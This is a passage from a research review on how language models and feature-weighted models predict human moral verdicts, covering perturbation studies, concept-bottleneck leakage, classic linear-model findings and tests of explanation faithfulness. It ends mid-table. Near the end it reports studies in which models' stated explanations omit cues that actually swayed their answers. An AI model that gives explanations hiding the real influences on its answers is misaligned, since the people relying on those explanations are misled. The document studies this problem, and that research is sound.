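| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
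| Helping a man in a wheelchair *across* → *into* a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

People's average rating changed by 2.20 points per item, and GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. The human average changed sign on eight of the thirty items, while GPT-4o-mini's did not change sign on any.

The correlations between models and people fell from 0.97 to 0.99 on the original items to 0.46 to 0.64 on the revised ones. Judging by the published averages, all the original items were plainly good or plainly bad, with no human average between −1.96 and 2.40. Someone who gave every good act the same high rating and every bad act the same low rating would therefore have a correlation of 0.99 with people, as high as the models. If that person ignored the edits and repeated the same ratings for the revised items, the correlation would still be 0.52.

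| Rater | Correlation with people, revised items |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 |
| Repeating "good" or "bad" from the originals | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 |
| Centaur | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 |

The two GPT models did about as well as if they had ignored the edits. Llama did somewhat better. Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, performed almost the same as Llama.

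The two studies are therefore compatible. Dillion and colleagues found that a language model can tell good acts from bad ones across a wide range of actions, and Schröder and colleagues found that models with this ability can miss the detail that decides a case. But the test Schröder and colleagues used has weaknesses. Some of the revised items are bizarre, such as painting a neighbour's dog or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed much more about the revised items than the originals. People also gave a positive average rating to pushing a man in a wheelchair into traffic, so some of them presumably misread the sentence too. The four models are old or small by current standards, and newer ones may miss fewer of these details. Schröder and colleagues note that larger models have already become better at handling negation, a well-known source of such errors.

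The items that Schröder and colleagues describe as reworded change the facts but keep most of the original words, so of the four kinds of novelty, they are new scenarios in old wording. A feature-weighted model could also fail on them, because it would need a feature for whether the prisoners were guilty, and the language model that marks the features would have to detect the word "rightfully".

### The same facts in other words

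A feature-weighted model has an advantage when the wording of a case changes but the facts don't. Its prediction depends only on the feature values, so if those stay the same, the prediction does too. One description of the doctor's case might say that the patient begged to die, and another that he formally requested an end to his life. If both descriptions get a 1 for consent and a 1 for financial gain, the model gives them the same probability, 0.43.

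This guarantee applies only once the features have their values. In COMETH a language model assigns those values, so the wording can still affect the verdict through them. A language model has already marked the farmer's unarmed stranger as an "armed attacker", and saying that the stranger "crept" toward the barn might make that mistake more likely.

If the verdict did change, a researcher could find the cause by comparing the two rows of marks, but nobody seems to have measured how stable the marks are. Morlat and colleagues report no test with reworded scenarios and say that COMETH works best when scenarios have a consistent sentence structure.

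Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a large test of this kind on end-to-end language models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used, and had a separate language model edit each post in eleven ways. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

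Three of the edits were superficial, such as changing the weather. Two changed the point of view, for instance by retelling the post in the third person. The other six added a short persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing." In a separate test, the researchers did not edit the posts but changed how they asked for the verdict.

| Change | Cases | Verdicts that changed |
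|---|---|---|
| Superficial edit | All posts | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | All posts | 10.8% |
| Point of view | All posts | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 100 selected posts | 22.5% |
| Explanation before verdict | 100 selected posts | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the post | 100 selected posts | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after superficial edits as noise, because three identical runs on the same post disagreed 8.3% of the time. This comparison overstates the noise. The 8.3% is how often at least one of three runs differs from the others, but the researchers ran each edited post only once and compared the result with the majority verdict on the original. If the runs are split between two verdicts, a single new run will differ from the majority one third to two thirds as often as three runs will disagree. The noise level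 is therefore roughly 3% to 6%, so the superficial edits probably did have a small effect.

The point of view mattered more. But the researchers also removed the forum's slang from these versions and adapted the instructions to the new format, so point of view may not explain all of the 24.3%.

The researchers conclude that how the models are asked matters more than anything in the post. The figures don't fully support this, because the two tests used different mixtures of cases. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable. The researchers chose the 100 posts so that the four verdicts were equally common, which gave more weight to fragile cases. The 55% figure is also less reliable because models that received only the post often replied with advice instead of a verdict, and another language model had to infer which verdict they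 meant. Two people who did the same for a sample of replies agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

Even so, moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of the verdicts on identical text. Models that reason at length before answering weren't much steadier, changing an average of 19.4% of their verdicts on the wider set of 1,200 original and edited posts.

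Some of the persuasive remarks, however, add information. If the other party has "done this kind of thing before", a reasonable judge might well change the verdict. Some of the effects were unexpected. In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

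People never judged the edited posts, so it is unclear how many of these changes are errors. People, too, might think worse of a man who insists on his innocence. A model meant to predict human judgement should respond to wording wherever people do, and a feature-weighted model can't do this if its features leave out the narrator's tone.

### How circumstances shift a verdict

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did ask people about the changed versions. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas from the same collection that supplied COMETH's six actions. In each, a person can follow a moral rule or break it. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

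The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

- The consequentialist variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing more crimes by the gang.
- The emotional variation describes the suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational variation replaces strangers with people close to the reader, so the hostages become "your family".

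The relational variation changes a fact, so it is a new scenario for a known action. The emotional variation is closer to new wording, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put every version to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the two options, and estimated the probability of breaking the rule. The effect of a variation is

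$$\text{shift} = p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{variation}) - p(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{base case})$$

Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variation had the largest average effect. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the base cases shifted about as much as the others.

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw one version of each dilemma. Their answers shifted by an average of 12.2 points for the relational variation, 10.5 for the emotional and 8.3 for the consequentialist, a different order from that of most models. This difference is uncertain because, with about 33 people per version of each dilemma, the 4-point gap between the relational and consequentialist averages has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The instructions also told people to go with their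 gut feeling, which might have increased the shifts for the emotional and relational versions.

The researchers then asked whether models that agree with people on the base cases also shift in the same places. They sorted each base case into "break the rule", "ambiguous" or "follow the rule" and counted how often a model and the people fell into the same category. For the shifts, they used a rank correlation, which is high if the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most. These are the most closely aligned models from each of six providers:

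| Model | Agreement on base cases | Consequentialist shifts | Emotional shifts | Relational shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 base cases but had the highest correlations for two of the three variations. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on base cases doesn't imply agreement on how context shifts judgements, which is plausible. A person who checks a language model only on standard cases therefore learns little about how it will respond when the circumstances change.

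The low correlations are weaker evidence that the models really shift differently from people. For a single dilemma, the human shift has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that predicted people's true shifts perfectly would have only a modest correlation with such noisy measurements. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and only three of the eighteen in the table do.

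A feature-weighted model learns these shifts directly from people. If "the victim is a relative" is a feature, its weight estimates how much that fact changes human judgement. But the estimate may not carry over to other actions. Averaged over the 22 language models, making the victim or beneficiary a relative added 4 points for dilemmas about killing and 16 for dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure. If people vary similarly, a weight learned from dilemmas about killing would be misleading for other acts. The emotional variation is also a problem, because people's judgements shifted by about 10 points when the facts had hardly changed, and a model with no feature for vivid suffering would predict no shift.

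### Noticing the relevant facts

Survey scenarios are short, and almost every detail in them matters. Real descriptions include many irrelevant details, so a judge first has to notice which facts count. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) call this ability moral sensitivity and argue that the usual tests leave it out.

They ran two experiments with six language models. In the first, the models and a group of lay people read twelve short cases from published research, listed the morally relevant features, weighed them and drew a conclusion. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without an answer key. The second experiment used twelve new cases based on unpublished stories, with the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and without morally loaded words. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source of answers a score $\beta$ relative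 to the lay people. The chance that raters prefer a model's answer to the lay answer is then $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. For identifying the relevant features, the scores correspond to these chances:

| Model | Published cases | New, unfiltered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
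| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models did better than the lay people on the published cases and none did worse, but on the new cases three did worse and none did better. The differences are fairly small, since even Claude's answer would win about two comparisons in five.

The lay answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the result reversed. There are at least two possible explanations. The new cases were unfiltered, so the models may have struggled to pick out the relevant facts. The new cases were also unpublished, and the models may have done well on the published ones partly because they had seen them in training. Kilov and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiments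 don't separate them.

Professional philosophers didn't clearly beat the lay people either. Perhaps noticing what matters in everyday conflicts takes no special training, or perhaps the raters responded partly to style. The study covers only 24 cases, all about conflicts between individuals, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

A pipeline such as COMETH depends on this ability more when the language model names the features than when it marks them. To name them, the model has to work out what matters, whereas a marking question such as "Is there explicit consent?" already points to the relevant fact. Marking is therefore probably easier in a long, cluttered description, though Kilov and colleagues didn't test this. In Kwon and colleagues' study, GPT-4's own features worked about as well as published ones, but the scenarios were short and contained little irrelevant detail.

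### New judges

A language model agrees with some groups of people more than others. In one of their five datasets, Dillion and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 for men and women and for different age groups, but they don't expect this to hold everywhere. Language models are likely to be most accurate about English speakers in the West, who wrote much of the training text. Dillion and colleagues say the models can't represent people who are missing from that text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. They also cite research in which most models failed to capture the opinions of Americans who were over 65 or highly religious.

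Describing the intended population in the prompt may not change a model's answers much. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of 125 and 742 people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The models' ratings changed little when the prompts reproduced each group's version of the story and its demographic profile. Wu and Dreher point out that this comparison can't isolate the effect of taking a different group's perspective, because the story changed along with the profile.

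A feature-weighted model doesn't adapt by itself either. COMETH's contexts and weights would stay the same if someone used them to predict verdicts in Tanzania. They would be easier to update, though. A researcher could keep the scenarios and features, survey the new population and refit the weights, and the change in each weight would show where the two groups differ. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they fitted weights for individuals. Refitting works only if the model already includes the features that matter to the new population. If they care whether a thief stole from an elder, and the model has no feature for that, no choice of weights will reflect it.

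## What do the weights of a transparent model explain?

A weight alone shows only how the model computes its predictions. If a researcher refits the doctor model to answers from another country and the weight on consent falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the drop is not enough to conclude that people there care less about consent.

Given the feature values, the weights correctly explain the model's output by construction, even if someone picked them at random. Using them to explain people's answers requires further evidence that consent affected those answers.

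*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. If swelling often accompanies knee arthritis but doesn't cause it, a model can still use swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can then improve the prediction, even though making a knee swell wouldn't cause arthritis.

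### Predicting judges without describing them

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they fitted weighted sums to human judgments. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two judges who each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum correlated at 0.95 with one judge's ratings and at 0.83 with the other's. It left almost nothing to explain in the first judge's ratings, because their reliability was only 0.88 when the judge repeated the task some days later.

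Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. The fitted weights agreed closely with the points given by the judge with the 0.83, but less closely with those given by the judge with the 0.95, whose formula predicted better. Either the formula or the judge may have been wrong about what mattered, and we can't tell which from the quality of the fit.

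In another case, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a formula from this description, and it correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against generalising from one person.

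The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. A formula for someone's judgements can likewise be correct at one level and leave the underlying process open. Hoffman's mathematical example uses two quantities, $X$ and $Y$, that are never negative:

$$\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY} = X+Y$$

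A judge who squares, multiplies and takes a root can give exactly the same answers as one who just adds, so even perfect prediction wouldn't reveal which method a judge uses. This didn't trouble Hoffman, who thought a formula that predicts well describes judgement well enough for scientific purposes. Such a formula is enough for forecasting verdicts, but not for telling the doctor that people blamed him because of the house.

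### Why crude weights predict well

A weighted sum can predict well even when its weights are plainly wrong. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which people predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, and researchers then fitted a weighted sum to those predictions. The sum usually predicted the outcome better than the person it imitated. A popular explanation was that the fitted weights captured the person's policy but not their lapses in applying it.

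Dawes and a colleague tested this explanation with random weights. They made sure only that each weight had the right sign, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome | Human judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
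| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On average, the random weights did about as well as the weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better than both. So the success of the fitted weights is poor evidence that they captured any judge's policy.

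Different weighted sums of the same features tend to rise and fall together. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still correlate at 0.80, even though they give the larger weight to different variables. If the features are positively correlated, the sums correlate even more strongly. Predictive accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right features and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thinks people are much better at this than at combining the features.

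The ellipses are the most instructive case because the experimenters chose the true rule. They gave each ellipse numbers for its size ($i$), eccentricity ($j$) and greyness ($k$), and set its value at $ij + jk + ik$. Every term multiplies two properties, so no property affects the value on its own. Yet the sum of the three properties had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. For example, an ellipse with properties 2, 2 and 2 and one with properties 1, 2 and 3 both have a sum of 6, and their true values are close, at 12 and 11. A researcher who saw only the correlation might conclude that the rule was a sum. The psychologist may therefore have described his elaborate method correctly, even though a sum predicted his ratings slightly better.

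Small samples make the weights even harder to interpret. According to Dawes, ordinary regression needs about 15 or 20 observations per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. COMETH has about two scenarios per feature. Its L2 penalty helps, and learning the weights seems to have improved prediction, since COMETH did worse without learned weights. But with so little data, the size of an individual weight could easily change if the researchers wrote fifty new scenarios.

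### Features that always occur together

Sometimes the data can't determine the weights at all, however many people answer. Suppose that in every euthanasia scenario in a survey, the patient either is terminally ill and has consented, or is neither ill nor consenting. The two features together raise the score by 2. The model's score is

$$z = 0.2 + w_C\,x_{\text{consent}} + w_T\,x_{\text{terminal}}$$

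and because $x_{\text{consent}}$ always equals $x_{\text{terminal}}$, only the sum $w_C + w_T$ affects the predictions. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) all fit equally well. Read as explanations of people, they say that only consent matters, that both matter equally, and that terminal illness makes people less supportive.

| Case | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
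| Neither feature | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Consent only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Terminal illness only | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The models' predictions differ only for the last two cases, which the survey doesn't contain. Cross-validation on the survey's scenarios can't detect the problem, because the held-out scenarios also have both features or neither.

Software with an L2 penalty will still return a single pair of weights. The sums of the squared weights are 4, 2 and 10, so it selects (1, 1), although the penalty shrinks both weights equally, leaving their total slightly below 2. This choice has nothing to do with how anyone thinks. If the researcher had coded the presence of consent as 2 instead of 1, the weights would have to satisfy $2w_C + w_T = 2$, and the software would select approximately $w_C = 0.8$ and $w_T = 0.4$. Consent would then contribute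 about 1.6 to the score and terminal illness 0.4, so consent would look four times as important as illness even though people's answers hadn't changed.

Real data can come close to this extreme. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and ballistics experts rated the options for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Dawes reports that the two risks were almost perfectly correlated. Anyone who fitted weights to officials' preferences among those bullets would have had trouble telling which risk the officials cared about.

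A feature can also get its weight from something that isn't on the list. Suppose people rate the doctor on a numerical scale, and pressure from the patient's relatives lowers their ratings by 3 points, but the inheritance has no effect. If there is pressure in 80% of the scenarios with an inheritance and 20% of those without, ratings will average 1.8 points lower when there is an inheritance. A model with no feature for pressure will give the inheritance a weight of −1.8. The weight will predict ratings well in similar scenarios, but it will be the wrong explanation of why people objected.

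### Randomised vignettes

A researcher can avoid both problems by writing short cases, called vignettes, and setting each feature at random. Separate coin flips could decide whether the patient is terminally ill, whether he consents, whether the doctor inherits and whether relatives apply pressure. The survey then includes patients who consent but aren't ill, and doctors are no longer more likely to inherit when relatives apply pressure.

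People's answers to the last two cases in the table would distinguish the three models, given enough judges. With 17 judges, a support rate of 77% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so one vignette would not reliably distinguish 77% from 90%. With 200 judges, the standard error is 3 points. Answers to all four combinations would also show whether the effects add up. Terminal illness might matter a great deal when the patient consents and not at all when he doesn't, in which case no single weight would describe its effect.

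COMETH's scenarios don't have this design, because Morlat and colleagues wrote them first and had a language model find the features afterwards. If "Rural barn" and "Late at night" both occur only in the farmer's scenario, the survey can't separate their effects. Agrawal's team, by contrast, checked their model's finding about criminals in a new experiment.

Even in a randomised study, readers fill in what a vignette leaves out, so someone reading about a healthy man who asks to die may assume that he is depressed. The measured effect of removing the illness then includes the effect of that assumption. Some combinations of circumstances may also be too strange for people to take seriously. Such a study can show which circumstances change verdicts without showing how people combine them, because someone who adds up considerations and someone who follows a more complicated rule could give the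 same responses.

### The step before the weights

Even for the model itself, the weights explain only what happens once the features have values. In COMETH, a language model names the features and marks each scenario for them. The weights show exactly how marking the farmer's stranger as an armed attacker affected the prediction, but nobody can read off why the language model marked the stranger that way.

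Research on concept bottleneck models, most of it about images, shows how much such a step can hide. These models first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts. Koh and colleagues built one that graded arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

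The X-ray models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the bird photos. The concept model misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained both of its parts together, and about 24% when they trained the parts separately. Joint training helps because the model can adjust its concepts to suit the final task, but an adjusted concept may no longer quite match its name.

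Koh and colleagues regarded accurate concept predictions as a sign that a model's concepts match the real ones. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) disputed this. They checked which parts of the input the concepts depended on and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. However, they used post-hoc explanation methods, which can be unfaithful themselves.

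### How a named concept can hide other information

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a simpler demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image and should have been useless. Half of the digits were odd, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate, but the model was 69% accurate.

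It could do this because each concept was a probability rather than a yes or no. For example, a 9 might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.0001 (these values are invented). Neither digit is a 4, but the difference in probability helps to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage because the probability carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. The part of the model that predicted the concepts wasn't trained on whether digits were odd or even, so leakage can occur without any training on the final task.

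Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, the best possible from those values alone, because the missing number decides every case in which the two disagree. The model that learned its own concepts scored 0.999, so its two learned concepts must have carried information about the third number.

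This made the weights misleading. The true rule counts all three concepts equally, but the learned weights overstated the importance of one. Similarly, a moral model might appear to rely on consent when its "consent" values also reflect how ill the patient is.

COMETH marks each feature as one or zero, which rules out leakage through small differences in confidence, but leakage can still happen in other ways. The language model reads the whole scenario before it marks each feature, so a 1 for "Armed attacker" may partly reflect a general impression that the farmer was in danger. The weight on that feature would then partly measure that impression. The marks can also carry a lot of such information, because 25 of them can form more than 33 million different rows, and each action has only fifty scenarios. This problem is separate from the possible leak of human judgements into the choice of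 features and could occur without it.

### Proposed remedies

Mahinpei and colleagues tried or discussed several ways to stop leakage, and none worked completely.

- **Training the concepts first.** The model then can't adapt its concepts to the final task. But the digit model that reached 69% was trained in this way.
- **Adding spare concepts without names.** *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the idea behind this, which is that too few concepts force extra information into the named ones. In Mahinpei's test, the spare concept didn't reliably take over the missing information.
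- **Removing correlations between concepts.** Quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, and the researchers could still predict each concept from the others' representations.
- **Rounding concepts to yes or no.** This removes the confidence values, but the researchers found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

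*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised way to limit information and favours limiting it directly during training. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend involving experts who can refine the concepts.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make predictions worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts. In the digit example the best is 50%, so the leakage is 19 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well their true values and the model's values predict the answer. If these concepts predict well only with the model's values, those values probably contain extra information. Both tests would work for COMETH if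 people also marked the features.

Information theory offers another definition. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer $Y$ if the model's version of the concept, $\hat{C}$, is more informative than the true concept, $C$:

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned this idea into a score and added a second score for the information that concepts carry about each other. They report that the scores predict well how a model responds when someone corrects its concepts.

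However, a model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four types of model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, while a type called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A language model that listed a scenario's features accurately and then ignored them would also score low.

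Replacing the model's feature values with ones assigned by people tests for two problems. If the predictions don't change where the values do, the model isn't using the features. If the predictions get worse, the original values may have contained useful information that the feature names don't describe. In Kwon's study of rule-breaking, the values assigned by people improved the predictions, which is mildly reassuring about the features used there.

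### Is some leakage acceptable?

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to be useful. He compared two models that identified birds using the same 22 named concepts. The model that used only those concepts was right 47.6% of the time, while the one that also had 500 unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time.

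The larger model still seemed to use the named concepts sensibly. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained it to give the right answer when he supplied the true concepts, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that 4.3 were the same on average, about as many as between two training runs of the smaller model (4.5). Without the special training, only 2.0 were the same.

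But 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, so similar top weights don't show that the named concepts determined the prediction in a particular case. The difference of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed values often determined it. If a moral model worked this way, its explanation could accurately list a large weight on the inheritance even though unnamed values changed the verdict.

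Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that with an incomplete list of features, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining the model's predictions with explaining people's judgements. If the doctor model has only consent and financial gain, its list is badly incomplete, but those two features and the baseline fully explain its prediction of 0.43. They can't fully explain why people judged the doctor as they did. Allowing leakage may bring the model's predictions closer to people's judgements, but the weights would then no longer fully explain those predictions.

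### The same verdict on different grounds

Researchers can also ask people why they reached a verdict. Machidon and colleagues, whose study included the driver with the stolen car, asked people and language models for their reasons. They chose 100 items from each of five parts of ETHICS, a set of moral questions. In three parts, the people and models picked their reasons from fixed lists. One list had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven models.

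When respondents could choose several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If a person chose harm and respect and a model chose only harm, the overlap would be 0.5. The last two rows of this table show simple agreement instead, because respondents chose only one option.

| Grounds | Between people | Between the three strongest models | Between people and all models |
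|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main problem with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reasons about what people deserve | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The strongest models resembled one another more than people did. People agreed with models less than with one another, but the gap never exceeded 0.10. The last column also includes four smaller models, so it may not represent the strongest ones.

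People and models differed consistently in some ways. For everyday wrongs, harm was the most common principle for both, but respect made up 26% of the strongest models' choices and 18% of people's. For excuses, keeping promises was people's most common principle, at 27%, but it was much less common among the models' choices.

Some of these differences involve items on which people and models reached different verdicts, because the researchers calculated the shares from all items. In one item, someone who has sold a customer a good truck claims to deserve favourable publicity from him. People thought this reasonable and the strongest models didn't, so they gave different reasons. Across the items about what someone deserves, people chose "deserved" 52% of the time and the strongest models 44%. These models disagreed with the majority's verdict on 12% to 18% of the items, which is enough to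 produce that gap even if they gave the same reasons as people whenever they agreed on the verdict.

The result for excuses is stronger. The same three models matched the majority's verdict on 88% to 94% of these items but chose "morally wrong" as the main problem at least 19 percentage points more often than people, who preferred "irrelevant". Disagreement about verdicts is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

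It may still reflect the list as much as moral thinking. For example, a car's being stolen is both irrelevant to the toll and morally wrong, but respondents had to choose one. The five annotators all had broadly Central European backgrounds, and the researchers selected the items for moral substance and tried only one set of instructions. People's choices are also self-reports, which can differ from the weights that best predict a person's verdicts, as they did for Hoffman's judges.

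These differences could matter for a pipeline in which a language model names the features. If the model tends to overlook promises, its list may leave them out, and fitting the weights to human judgements can't add a missing feature. COMETH did worst on lies, where trust and truthfulness presumably matter most. But the features that Morlat and colleagues wrote by hand did no better on lies, so the language model's omissions can't fully explain the poor result.

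## Do a language model's stated reasons match its choices?

Machidon and colleagues compared the grounds that people and models gave for their verdicts, but didn't test whether those grounds had produced the verdicts. A basic test for a language model is to delete one fact, such as the doctor's inheritance, and ask for a new verdict. There are four possible results:

| | Explanation mentioned the inheritance | Explanation left it out |
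|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | It named a real influence | It omitted a real influence |
| Verdict stays the same | The stated reason may have had no influence | No sign of a problem |

The test needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when outsiders can't examine the model's internal computation.

An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a real influence can leave the label the same, as it can in COMETH. Suppose that, in the feature-weighted model of the doctor, pressure from relatives also lowered the score by 2.0. Deleting the inheritance would raise the probability of support from 0.09 to 0.43, but the label would still be "no support". Comparing the probabilities would reveal the influence, though estimating them for a language model usually means asking the same question many times.

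Turpin, Michael and colleagues used an early form of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue that pushed the model toward one answer, such as a hint about what the user believed, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Some explanations left out cues that had influenced the answer.

### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues are becoming less useful for testing explanations because newer models often resist them, leaving no influence for an explanation to disclose. They instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question.

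The observer is another language model, which they call the predictor. It sees a question, the answer that the model under test gave, and a second question that differs in a few details. It predicts the answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the original answer and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

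The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the gain is 0.05 divided by 0.25, or 0.20. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is also five percentage points, but its gain is 0.50 because it removes half of the errors. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. Six of their seven datasets are tables of cases, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. The researchers also randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first.

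All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. These five show the range of results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
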